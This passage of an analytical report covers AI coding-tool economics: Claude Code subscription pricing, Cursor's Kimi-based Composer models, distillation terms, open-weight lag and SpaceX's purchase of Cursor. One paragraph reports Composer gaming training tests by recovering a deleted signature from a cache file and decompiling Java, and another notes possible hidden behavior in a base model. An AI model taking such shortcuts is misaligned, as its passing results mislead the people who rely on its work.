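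Both companies can use the fees of light users to pay for heavy ones, but the vendor needs far more of them. If light and median users are equally common, the vendor gains an average of $80 on each and needs 60 of them to cover one heavy user, while the supplier gains an average of $182 on each and needs only three.

If 5 percent of subscribers are heavy users and the rest are evenly split between light and median users, the average subscriber uses $364 of tokens at list price. The vendor would have to charge $364 to break even, and the supplier about $55. If the supplier prices its plan between those amounts, the vendor cannot match it without losing money. Raising the vendor's fee to $364 would not solve the problem, because light users would leave and the average cost of serving the remaining subscribers would rise above $364.

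A vendor can match Claude Code's price if it includes less usage. Cursor's Ultra plan includes $400 of usage, which caps the loss on a heavy user at $200, an amount that two or three ordinary subscribers can cover. But this gives heavy users a strong reason to move to Claude Code, where the same fee could buy about 12 times as much usage. Losing them would improve the vendor's margin, but a company that sells programming tools can hardly do without the programmers who use them most.

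The example understates the supplier's cost when computing power is short, because each token a subscriber uses is one the supplier cannot sell through the API. The research firm SemiAnalysis, in *Claude Code is the Inflection Point*, expected a shortage of computing power to hold back Anthropic's growth. If API customers would have bought the same tokens at list price, the heavy subscriber cost Anthropic close to $5,000 in lost sales, even though Anthropic spent much less to serve that subscriber.

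The gap does not extend to large companies. By April 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI charged enterprise customers API list prices for using their programming tools, according to Willison's *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*. ChangeRadar's *Claude · Anthropic* lists Anthropic's self-service Enterprise plan in August at $20 per seat plus usage at API rates. Since then, the discounted tokens have come with plans for individuals and small teams.

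### Limits on Claude subscriptions in other companies' tools

Users could also get Claude at the lower subscription price inside another company's product if that product could send its requests through their Claude subscription. *Anthropic hits pause on Claude Agent SDK billing change for now* identifies this saving as the attraction for third-party tools and automated pipelines. Two such tools were OpenCode, an open-source alternative to Claude Code, and OpenClaw, an open-source agent used for office tasks as well as programming.

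Anthropic reserves subscription logins for "ordinary use of Claude Code and other native Anthropic applications," according to its *Legal and compliance* terms. Other developers must use API keys and pay per token. They may not offer a Claude login in their own products or route requests through their users' individual plans.

On April 4, 2026, Anthropic stopped OpenClaw users from drawing on their subscription limits and planned to extend the restriction to all third-party harnesses within weeks, The Next Web (2026) reported. Users could still run Claude in OpenClaw if they paid separately through pay-as-you-go billing, prepaid bundles or the API. Anthropic also gave them a one-time credit equal to a month's subscription, according to TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users*.

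The credit did not last long for heavy users. The Next Web put the increase at up to 50 times what some had paid before. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead* found that the agent now cost $25 to $50 a day, or $750 to $1,500 a month, for someone whose Claude subscription cost $100 or $200.

In May Anthropic announced a broader system, to start on June 15. Usage through third-party tools would no longer count against a plan's normal limits, but would draw on a new monthly credit of $20, $100 or $200, depending on the plan, spent at full API prices. This restored some of what OpenClaw users had lost in April, and Axios described it as the return of support for outside agents. But it was a large cut for users of Zed, whose editor can run Claude Code through an open protocol, because they had been drawing on their full subscription limits, which Zed valued at 15 to 30 times the API equivalent.

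On June 15 Anthropic announced that it was pausing the change, and its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) states that third-party apps would continue to draw on subscription limits for now. (The Agent SDK is Anthropic's kit for building other software on Claude Code's harness.) Even so, Junaid (2026), in *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps*, reported three weeks later that another open-source tool, Pi, warned users that Anthropic would bill them by the token, and that he could not use his subscription in OpenCode. The pause probably covered only tools that run on Anthropic's harness, leaving those with their own harness outside the subscription.

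In October Anthropic added monthly API credits on top of the existing limits. Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* lists a monthly credit of $100 for subscribers who pay $100 a month and $200 for those who pay $200. Team plans get $20 or $100 per seat, up to $500 in total, and the $20 Pro plan gets none. These credits buy tokens at API prices, so they do not extend the subscription discount to other companies' tools.

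#### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

Anthropic cited limited capacity and the need to put its core products first in an April email, according to Forrester. In May the company argued that its changes would support the ways most people use Claude.

The worked example gives some support to this argument. A flat fee is profitable only if most subscribers use much less than the limit allows, and an agent that runs all day without supervision may use all of it. In the example, the supplier's profit disappears once a quarter of subscribers are heavy users. Some harnesses also waste computing power. If a tool rewrites the early part of a conversation between rounds, the supplier's servers cannot reuse the stored text and have to process it again.

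But Anthropic already capped every subscriber's weekly usage, whichever tool the requests came from. The shortage was real, but Anthropic could have responded by lowering that cap for everyone or charging more for wasteful patterns of use. Instead, it chose a rule that favored Claude Code by putting the burden on people who preferred another company's software.

Developers objected to the cost and the explanation. InfoWorld's *Anthropic cuts OpenClaw access from Claude subscriptions, offers credits to ease transition* (2026) reports that subscribers questioned the stated rationale. OpenClaw's creator called the April decision a betrayal of open-source developers, though he had worked for OpenAI since February. When a Claude Code product manager explained the May plan on X, critics called it "gaslighting" and said they were moving to Codex. Junaid argued that Anthropic has less reason to fix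 Claude Code's faults when its subscribers cannot use their discount in a better interface.

Zed told its users to expect more such changes and recommended an editor that works with many agents, which is the kind it sells.

#### OpenAI's different approach

OpenAI used the dispute to recruit customers. As Anthropic announced its May plan, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered new business customers two months of free Codex usage. Zed listed Codex among the agents its users could run inside the editor and noted that several of these agents still came with subscriptions that subsidized heavy use.

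OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices differed less than their publicity suggested. In April OpenAI had itself switched Codex from per-message to per-token pricing on individual and business plans, and large companies paid the API price. Axios described OpenAI's generosity as the opposite of Anthropic's approach "at least for now," and expected every supplier to give up unlimited use eventually. According to Axios, Anthropic had restricted usage sooner because the programmers who made the heaviest use of agents preferred Claude, and the company was struggling to find enough computing power for them.

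Competition soon pushed limits up again. Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 25 percent from September 14 (Saini, *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*, 2026). On October 30 OpenAI doubled the allowances on several Codex plans. At about the same time Anthropic removed a separate five-hour limit for verified subscribers to its $200 plan (智东西, *Claude官宣取消5小时限额！ChatGPT负责人：最好宣布28天重置期*, 2026). It also renamed that plan Ultra, the name Cursor uses for its own $200 plan, but left the price and weekly limit unchanged (EconoTimes, *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers*, 2026). These changes helped people who used the suppliers' own products but not vendors that bought through the API.

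### How far customers moved to Claude Code

The Information reported that companies moved to Claude Code "en masse" between late 2025 and early 2026, often from Cursor and GitHub Copilot. In March, Fortune (2026) quoted a Cursor investor who said several startups in his portfolio were leaving Cursor. The consulting firm that fought over its Cursor renewal expected to pay Anthropic at least $10 million in 2026, after paying it almost nothing in 2025. Sanofi's chief digital officer, Emmanuel Frenehard, said he might not renew with Cursor because "I get a better deal with Claude Code."

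Amplifying's *Claude Code vs Cursor* attributes 12.5 million public GitHub commits (saved sets of changes) to Claude and 1.1 million to Cursor. It also counts 4.2 million pull requests, or proposed changes, from Claude Code and 614,000 from Cursor's background agent. These estimates leave out private code, which is what most companies work on. They probably also miss much of the code that programmers write with Cursor's help but commit under their own names.

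Cursor's annualized revenue nearly tripled between November 2025 and the spring of 2026, when customers were supposedly leaving. Amplifying later put it at $4 billion. Amplifying's figure for Claude Code, more than $2.5 billion, dates from February 2026, so the two are not comparable. Cursor lost some customers and much of its lead, but the market was growing fast enough for its sales to rise substantially anyway.

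### Below-cost pricing or a better product

Ding argues that Anthropic set Claude Code's price to drive out companies that resold its models. Ding estimates that a Claude Code user paid about a fifth as much per token as Cursor did, and that Anthropic accepted margins close to zero to maintain that gap. The motive is plausible, since a reseller can quickly switch its users to a rival's model.

The evidence does not show that Anthropic sold subscriptions below the cost of serving them. In the worked example, the supplier gains $173 on the median subscriber and loses money only on extreme users. When Anthropic introduced weekly limits, it said they would affect fewer than 5 percent of subscribers. The company reported its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, on revenue of $11.6 billion (Williams, 2026, *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*). That result covers every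 product, so it does not show the margin on subscriptions, which also have to help pay for research and training. Still, it is hard to reconcile with large losses on Anthropic's best-known product.

The evidence shows that Anthropic sold tokens to its own subscribers for much less than it charged Cursor. This price gap can hurt a reseller as much as pricing below cost, and whether it is illegal depends on tests that differ between the United States and Europe. Cursor also took part in the price war by selling consumer plans at a loss.

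The rival explanation is that Claude Code was better suited to what programmers now wanted. Cursor's managers took this view. On January 5, 2026, they called a staff meeting titled "War Time," according to QOSHE's *Cursor Goes To War For AI Coding Dominance* (2026), a copy of the opening of the Forbes article. Over the holidays, employees had tried Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and found that developers no longer needed to check every line it wrote. They could give an agent a general instruction and get back a finished feature. Further passages from the article, quoted in *The future of Cursor is becoming claude code?* (2026), describe the problem for Cursor. Its main product was an editor in which people and AI refined code together, and programmers would need it less if they stopped editing code.

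A better model cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Cursor also sold Anthropic's models, including Opus. The two products differed in price and in how they let people work with the model, and these differences reinforced each other. Once Opus could complete long tasks alone, programmers wanted to give it such tasks, which use the most tokens, so the price gap mattered much more than it had when people mostly asked for small edits.

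Large companies offer a partial test, since they lost the subscription discount when Anthropic moved them to usage-based pricing. Their costs surged, The Information reports, yet many stayed with Claude Code even as OpenAI's Codex and Chinese open-weight models improved. That favors the explanation that Claude Code is the better product, although some companies may have stayed because switching was too much trouble. Anthropic also kept a price advantage after the discount ended, because it can make a large profit selling at list price, while a vendor that buys at list price must charge more to make any profit. Even so, Claude Code was not always the cheaper choice. Its bills rose faster than Cursor's over six months of 2026, according to data from the routing firm Weave cited by The Next Web.

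Ding also made a prediction that bears on Anthropic's motive. Ding expected that, with Cursor on its way to a new owner, Anthropic would no longer need to subsidize Claude Code and would raise prices and tighten limits over the following four quarters. By the end of October, the $200 plan for individual subscribers still cost the same and allowed more use. However, the four quarters are not over, and Ding named competition from OpenAI as the main thing that could stop Anthropic from raising prices.

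## Cursor trains its own models on open weights

Cursor could also cut its bill from Anthropic by sending Claude fewer requests. In October 2025 it released Composer, its own model for the long programming jobs that use the most tokens. It made in-house models a priority in January 2026, at the time of the "War Time" meeting. Cursor built Composer 2 and 2.5 by taking an open-weight model from Moonshot, a Chinese company, and training it further on code.

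### Which requests need a frontier model

Most requests an editor sends to a model are easy but need a quick answer. The most common is completion, in which the editor predicts the next few words or lines while the programmer types. A prediction is useless once the programmer has typed the line, so a small, fast model suits the job better than a slower, more capable one. Cursor had its own completion model, Tab, before it had Composer.

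Applying edits is similar. A large model can write only the altered lines, and a small model then merges them into the file, which is mostly copying. If a frontier model rewrote a 10,000-token file to change one line, the output alone would cost 15 cents at Sonnet's list price.

Frontier models are worth their price when the work needs judgment, such as planning a change across many files or tracing an unfamiliar bug. Cursor built Composer for the many tasks of moderate difficulty. In its *Composer* announcement, Cursor conceded that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both outperformed the model, but said it was four times as fast as similarly capable models. According to Sacra's *Cursor builds Composer for fast coding*, Composer finished most turns in under 30 seconds, fast enough for a programmer to wait for the result.

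### From downloaded weights to a coding model

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains how Cursor made Composer 2, which it released in March 2026. The team compared several open-weight models, and the report names three, all Chinese: DeepSeek V3.2, Zhipu's GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The team tested how well the models knew software libraries, tracked a file through many edits, and predicted Cursor's private code. Kimi came first only on library knowledge, with 83.2 percent, and DeepSeek won the other two tests. Cursor chose Kimi because it was strong overall and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. Kimi has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, which keeps it fairly cheap to run.

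Cursor then continued Kimi's pretraining, using mostly code. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Most of this training used passages of 32,000 tokens, and a shorter phase used passages of 256,000 so that the model could follow long sessions. To check that this stage was worthwhile, the team gave three versions of a smaller model different amounts of it, then trained them all further in the same way. The versions that predicted code better also performed better at the end.

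The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a score for each attempt guides changes to its parameters. Cursor ran several attempts at every task. If two of four attempts succeed and score 1, and the other two fail and score 0, the average is 0.5. Training then makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely, with a weight of +0.5, and those in the failures less likely, with a weight of −0.5. If all four succeed equally well, the weights are zero and the model learns nothing, so Cursor had to keep finding harder tasks.

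The attempts ran in Cursor's harness, with the tools and instructions that customers use. Cursor could adjust the model to suit this harness, whereas vendors that buy a model have to adjust their harness instead.

Cursor also trained Composer to avoid wasted effort. It subtracted a penalty from the score:

C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)]

x combines the tokens, tool calls and turns in an attempt, while k and q set the shape of the curve. With illustrative values of k = 1 and q = 2, the penalty is x/(1 + x). The first unit of effort then adds 0.5 points to the penalty, and the eleventh adds less than 0.01. The model therefore learns to finish easy jobs quickly without giving up early on hard ones.

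Composer also learned to summarize its own work on long jobs and continue from the summary, which *Cursor ships Composer 2* puts at roughly 1,000 tokens. This reduces the main cost of long jobs, which comes from resending the whole conversation every round. The 80-round repair in the previous section used 7.92 million input tokens. If the model kept the original 20,000 tokens and replaced everything else with a 1,000-token summary after every ten rounds, the repair would use about 2.39 million, or 70 percent fewer.

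Cursor rented much of the computing power. Fireworks AI, which hosts open-weight models, used clusters in the United States and Europe to run the copies of Composer 2 that generated attempts at tasks during training. Cursor also keeps training Composer after release. Its *Composer* product page describes using customers' real interactions as a reward signal and shipping improved versions several times a day. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that this kind of learning from users will give closed laboratories an advantage over open models. But a vendor with many users can also train an open model this way.

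### Scores and prices from Composer 1 to Composer 2.5

Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the February 2026 version used the same pretrained model as the first Composer but 20 times as much reinforcement learning. Composer 2 followed on March 19 and Composer 2.5 on May 18. In early December, Composer 2.5 was still the newest version.

The table gives the percentage scores that Cursor published. In SWE-bench Multilingual, agents repair public software in several programming languages, and in Terminal-Bench, they carry out tasks by typing commands. CursorBench is Cursor's own test, and version 3.1 is harder than version 3.

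| Model | CursorBench 3 | CursorBench 3.1 | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | – | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | – | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Kimi K2.5, unmodified | 36.0 | – | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 52.2 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | – | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | – | 76.8 | 66.5 |
| Composer 2.5 | – | 63.2 | 79.8 | 69.3 |
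| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 61.6 | 80.5 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 59.2 | 77.8 | 82.7 |

The CursorBench 3.1 scores for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are for runs at their default settings. At higher effort settings, the two models scored 64.8 and 64.3, slightly above Composer 2.5.

Cursor built CursorBench from its engineers' own sessions because it found that public tests were a poor guide to usefulness. Its tasks are larger and vaguer than those in public tests. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, and the median request is 390 characters long. In one task, the agent gets a terse complaint about a false error message and has to trace it to a bug in esbuild, a third-party build tool, using logs that also contain unrelated warnings.

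Outsiders cannot rerun CursorBench because it is private, and Composer's lead over its base model, Kimi, depends heavily on the test. Composer 2 beat unmodified Kimi by 25 points on CursorBench and by 14 on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it led by 9 points when Kimi ran in Cursor's harness, but by less than 1 point over the 73.0 that Moonshot reported for Kimi. CursorBench may reflect the needs of Cursor's customers better than the public tests do, but Composer was also trained in the harness that CursorBench uses, on similar kinds of work, and its rivals were not.

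Independent tests still place Composer 2.5 near the top. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ranked it third on its index of coding agents and second on both time and cost per task. However, Composer 2.5 trailed GPT-5.5 by 13 points on Terminal-Bench.

Composer 2.5 costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a tenth of what Anthropic charged for Opus 4.6. But the default is a faster variant that costs $3 and $15, the same as Sonnet 4, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. The ten-round repair from the first section cost 26 cents with Sonnet. With the same number of tokens, it would cost about 8 cents with standard Composer 2.5 and 32 cents with the fast variant. The fast variant would cost more than Sonnet here because Cursor gives a smaller discount on repeated text. Customers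 who keep the default are therefore paying for speed. Cursor probably keeps most of the saving, which helps explain the recovery in its margins.

Improving the model also became harder. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2. For some of them, Cursor removed a feature from a working program, asked the model to rebuild it, and used the program's tests to check the result. The model sometimes took shortcuts, once recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file and another time decompiling Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. A vendor that trains its own model has to detect such shortcuts, or its training will reward them instead of the intended skill.

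### The dispute over naming Kimi

Cursor did not name a base model when it announced the first Composer. In a Hacker News discussion that leerob (2025) started, one commenter complained that Cursor had not said whether it pretrained the model itself or adapted an existing one. The commenter also objected that Cursor had grouped its rivals' scores together and used a test nobody else could run.

The question of Composer's base model came up again with Composer 2. Cursor's announcement credited the gains to its first continued pretraining run (AlternativeTo, *Cursor launches Composer 2 AI coding model, based on Kimi K2.5*) but did not mention Kimi. Reports soon identified Kimi as the base. On March 20, the day after the launch, Moonshot confirmed the reports in a message congratulating Cursor, and said that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks under an "authorized commercial partnership" (reproduced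 in Willison 2026). Cursor then began crediting Kimi. Rush named and thanked the Kimi team in *A technical report on Composer 2*, and the announcement of Composer 2.5 identified Kimi K2.5 as the base.

The omission mattered partly because of Kimi's license. Digital Applied's *Composer 2.5* (2026) describes it as a modified version of the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and sell software almost freely. The modification requires a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. Cursor's annualized revenue of $2 billion is about $167 million a month, over eight times the revenue threshold. The partnership may have set different terms, and Moonshot did not accuse Cursor of a breach in its message. A smaller vendor without such an agreement should expect the condition to apply once it passes either threshold.

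Customers also had reason to want to know which model Composer was built on. A company that forbids Chinese models cannot enforce that rule if the vendor does not name the base model. Cursor had presented Composer as evidence of its own research, so buyers could reasonably ask how much of the work was Moonshot's.

Cursor says that 85 percent of the computing behind Composer 2.5 went into Cursor's own additional training. If Moonshot's work accounts for the other 15 percent, Cursor used nearly six times as much computing as Moonshot. That is a substantial contribution, but it doesn't show how much of the model's ability came from Cursor's training. Reinforcement learning works only if the model can already solve some of its tasks, and Composer got that starting ability from Moonshot's Kimi model.

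#### Cognition's SWE models

Cognition, which bought Windsurf in 2025, took nearly the same approach. It released its SWE-1.5 model on October 29, 2025, the same day as the first Composer. Cognition trained it by reinforcement learning in Windsurf's harness, starting from an open-weight model that it did not name in its announcement. Cognition emphasized speed even more than Cursor did, and the chipmaker Cerebras served the model at up to 950 tokens a second.

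Windsurf's experience also shows the limits of owning a model. It released its first SWE models in May 2025, a few weeks before Anthropic cut Windsurf's supply of Claude, but users still requested Claude's return more than anything else.

### Distillation and the suppliers' terms

A vendor could improve its model faster by distilling a frontier model. The simplest method is to collect answers from the frontier model (the teacher) and train the vendor's model (the student) to reproduce them token by token. The student can learn more from each example if the vendor can see the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next token, because the probabilities also show which other tokens were nearly as likely.

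Training then reduces the distance between the two sets of probabilities. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all possible tokens of s × ln(s/t), where s is the student's probability for a token and t is the teacher's. Suppose an agent must choose between a nonexistent tool and a real one. The student gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the teacher 0.05 and 0.95. The divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.95), or about 1.14. If training moves the student to 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence falls to about 0.02.

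Cursor trained Composer 2.5 with a form of distillation that needs no outside teacher. When the model made a mistake during a long job, such as calling a tool that wasn't available, Cursor inserted a hint there, such as a list of the available tools. The model with the hint served as the teacher for the same model without it, so Composer learned to act as if it had seen the hint. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have done little to correct the mistake, because one bad call among hundreds hardly changes the final score.

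The suppliers' standard terms restrict the use of Claude or GPT as the teacher. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its services to train competing models, and OpenAI's forbid them to use outputs to develop competing models, though large customers may have negotiated different terms. Anthropic in turn promises not to train on its commercial customers' content. But it can still sell Claude Code in competition with Cursor, and its standard terms prevent Cursor from using the Claude answers it has paid for to make Composer a better substitute.

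To comply with its suppliers' terms, a vendor that offers several models has to separate sessions that ran on Claude or GPT from those that ran on its own model, and keep the former out of its training data. Public code is a harder problem. Much of it now comes from Claude, so a model trained on recent code will pick up some of Claude's habits even if the vendor never queries Claude. Cursor has not disclosed its additional training data, so outsiders cannot check how it handled either problem. There is no evidence that it broke its suppliers' terms.

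In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, which develops Kimi, and two other Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to distill Claude on a large scale. A vendor that builds on Kimi had no part in the alleged conduct but may still have to answer customers' questions about it.

### How far open-weight models trail

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached its score on an index by Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368.

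The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. Earlier flagship models were about two to six months behind at release.

Other measures give a longer lag. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models* finds four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train toward public tests, intentionally or not, so the longer estimate may better predict the lag on unfamiliar work. But many customers do not need frontier models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) concludes that open and closed models can both handle tasks that would take a person less than eight hours.

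A vendor also needs time to train. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on January 27, 2026, and Composer 2 came out 51 days later. Composer 2.5 still used K2.5 in May, although Moonshot had shipped K2.6 four weeks earlier, as Handy AI's *Model Drop* points out. If a vendor started with Kimi K3.1 Pro on December 3 and also took 51 days, its base would be 144 days behind the closed frontier at launch, assuming that closed models keep improving. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models no more than six months old. If the same six-month window applied to the vendor's model, about 38 days of it would be left at launch.

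Further training can make up much of this delay on the tasks it covers. On CursorBench, unmodified Kimi K2.5 scored 12 points below Claude Opus 4.5, while Composer 2 scored 3 points above the newer Opus 4.6. The delay therefore matters most for tasks the vendor did not train the model on, and for customers who choose a model by name.

#### What the lag costs a vendor

A hypothetical vendor charges each customer $20 a month and spends $18 of it on a frontier model, which leaves $2. Its own model would do the same work for $6, which would leave $14. The ratio of $6 to $18 is roughly that between standard Composer 2.5 and Sonnet in the repair example. Training the model and paying the research staff would cost $30 million a year.

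| Choice | Customers who leave | Monthly gain per original customer | Customers needed to recover $30 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own model only, no lag | None | $12.00 | 208,000 |
| Own model only, with a lag | A quarter | $8.50 | 294,000 |
| Half the work on each model | None | $6.00 | 417,000 |

In the middle row, three-quarters of the customers remain and bring in $14 each, or $10.50 per original customer, which is $8.50 more than before. The lag raises the number of customers the vendor needs by about 41 percent and costs it a quarter of its revenue. If the vendor keeps offering the frontier model as well, those customers stay, but it saves only half as much and still depends on its supplier. Cursor chose this mixed approach and could afford it because it had more than a million daily users in early 2026, although not all of them paid. A vendor with 20,000 subscribers would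 lose money in every row.

### Computing, Chinese weights and the next release

The $30 million in the example is an assumption, but Cursor's project was clearly large. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists 54 contributors. The training run used graphics chips in three regions, and the platform behind it can run hundreds of thousands of virtual machines in each cluster. Free weights spared Cursor the cost of the first stage of training, but the later stages used far more computing. A smaller vendor can save money by adapting a smaller model to a narrow job, such as code completion, but it still depends on a supplier for the hardest requests.

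Political resistance to Chinese models also limits this approach. Vendors can address the most direct objection by running Kimi's weights on American or European machines, so that customers' code need not go to China. But the original developer could still have trained hidden behavior into the model, and further training may not remove it. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open models in 2026 and declined to impose one. A future debate could end differently, and a ban on Chinese weights alone would have excluded all three base models that Cursor names.

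An American base would put a vendor further behind the closed frontier. Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka rates the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on December 3, 84 days more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. If training took another 51 days, a vendor that started from Ergo would launch on a base 228 days behind the frontier, well outside the six-month window.

Vendors also depend on developers continuing to release strong open models. Moonshot cannot take back Kimi K2.5, but it could keep its next model closed or release it under a stricter license. A vendor would then have to improve an aging model, find another base and repeat much of its own training, or pretrain a model from scratch. It cannot simply rebuild the existing base, because none of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with full information about its training data.

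Cursor began preparing to train from scratch while it still relied on Kimi. When it launched Composer 2.5 in May, it announced that it was training a much larger model with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times as much computing power. According to Huxiu's *Cursor发布1.5T参数新模型并推出Origin平台，SpaceX以600亿美元股票完成收购* (2026), a Chinese trade report, the new model has more than 1.5 trillion parameters, was trained on over 100,000 chips and is not based on Kimi. Few vendors could finance training on that scale. Cursor got the computing power by joining a company that makes its own frontier models.

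## SpaceX buys Cursor and OpenAI withdraws its models, 2026

Cursor got the computing power it needed by selling itself to Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had absorbed his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. The sale closed on August 14. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on November 12, because it did not trust the new owner. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and on December 2 it announced a new agreement that kept its models in Cursor's editor.

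### From an option to a purchase

In April SpaceX announced that it had the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year. If it didn't buy the company, it would pay $10 billion for the two companies' joint work. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) describes the deal as part of an effort to catch up with rivals in AI coding tools.

Buying Cursor would therefore cost SpaceX $50 billion more than not buying it. Cursor was reportedly trying to raise $2 billion from investors at that same valuation (Fortune, 2026). SpaceX could wait a few months to see whether the joint work went well, and Cursor would receive five times what it had hoped to raise even if SpaceX decided not to buy it.

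Cursor had few other ways to finance itself on that scale. Fortune had reported in March that Cursor's investors disagreed about the company's future. Some expected a stock-market listing, which would require Cursor to make much more money on each customer. Others expected a sale to a larger company such as OpenAI.

*SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion* (Nusca, 2026) reported that SpaceX agreed to the purchase in June, days after its own shares began trading at $135. The price was about 22 times Cursor's annualized revenue that spring and twice its valuation at the end of 2025, but SpaceX paid entirely in stock. Before the listing, The American Bazaar reported that SpaceX might seek a valuation of more than $1.75 trillion. At that valuation, Cursor cost SpaceX less than 3.5 percent of its shares.

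### Computing power for Cursor, programmers for Grok

SpaceX and Cursor each had something the other needed. SpaceX owned large data centers and the Grok family of frontier models, but too few people used Grok. The investor Tunguz calculates that xAI's weekly volume had fallen 90 percent from its peak by April, and that Anthropic was processing more than 100 times as much. Millions of programmers used Cursor, but it depended on models from companies that sold competing tools.

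The American Bazaar notes that a week before SpaceX announced the option, xAI was reportedly preparing to rent capacity in its data centers to Cursor. Cursor needed this computing power to train a model from scratch instead of adapting Moonshot's Kimi.

Cursor also gained a model from within its own corporate group. In July, before the sale closed, it released Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI, as the AI business is now called. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that every Cursor plan included the model.

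A group that owns both the editor and the model can avoid much of the price gap that hurt Cursor against Claude Code. Suppose a subscriber pays $200 a month and uses tokens with a list price of $1,000. If Cursor buys all of them from outside suppliers at list price, it loses $800. If 60 percent of the tokens come from the group's own models, and serving those costs 15 percent of list price, the group spends $400 on outside tokens and $90 on its own, so the loss falls to $290. If all the tokens come from the group's models, they cost $150 and the group makes $50.

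The 15 percent is an estimate for Anthropic, and SpaceXAI's costs may be higher. But chips that would otherwise sit idle cost little extra to use, and the decline in Grok's traffic suggests that SpaceX had some.

These savings depend on programmers accepting Grok or Composer in place of Claude and GPT. Ehsan (2026) points out in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* that programmers had chosen Cursor partly because it did not seem to favor any company's models. After the sale, Cursor's owner had a financial reason to steer them toward Grok, and every outside supplier was selling to a competitor's subsidiary.

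### OpenAI's notice of August 28

OpenAI's contract with Cursor contained a change-of-control clause, which lets one party end an agreement when someone buys the other. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that the clause gave it only a limited time to cancel. It proposed a shutoff on November 12, which it said was the longest notice the contract allowed.

The notice period was 76 days, and November 12 was 90 days after the sale closed. The clause may therefore have required any cancellation to take effect within 90 days of a change of owner, although neither company has published it. Under such a limit, OpenAI could have lost the right to cancel over the change of owner if it had waited to see how SpaceX behaved.

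Programmers could keep using OpenAI's existing models in Cursor during the notice period. But OpenAI said it would not provide future models, which ruled out Astra, the more powerful model it was about to release.

OpenAI gave two examples to justify its distrust, both involving companies that were now part of SpaceX. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter. It also said that Musk had admitted under oath earlier in 2026 that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service by training its models on the outputs of OpenAI's models. OpenAI added that xAI's own terms contained similar rules.

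Astra gave OpenAI a further reason for caution. The company said that more capable models brought "a new level of accountability" for how customers used them, and linked to its announcement about Astra's critical cyber capabilities. It relied on custom contracts to make sure large partners complied with its terms and provided adequate safety measures, but such contracts are less effective if the supplier expects the partner to break them.

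OpenAI objected to Cursor's new owner, which would control what Cursor did from then on. It did not accuse Cursor of misuse. It praised Cursor's team and product and called the decision "incredibly tough" after nearly four years of working together.

Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell, by then a SpaceX executive, responded that the companies were still talking. He said Cursor had treated OpenAI's platform as neutral infrastructure for years, according to Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Collab Following SpaceX Acquisition*. Vendors like to think of their suppliers this way, but Cursor's contract with OpenAI had never promised neutrality. It allowed OpenAI to leave if it disliked the buyer, and Cursor's founders sold the company with that clause in force.

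Still, Cursor's contract gave it far more time to prepare than Windsurf, which got less than a week's notice from Anthropic in 2025. Constantin observes that Europe's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider cuts them off.

### What a personal API key preserves

Even after a shutoff, programmers could have used OpenAI's models in Cursor by entering their own API keys. They would have kept the editor, their projects and the chat window where they instruct a model. Pipeline Mag's *OpenAI Cutting Off Cursor Shows Who Really Owns Your Coding Tool* (2026), an AI-generated article, reports, citing Cursor's documentation, that a personal key works in chat but not for Tab. This limit would have mattered little because Tab already ran on Cursor's own model.

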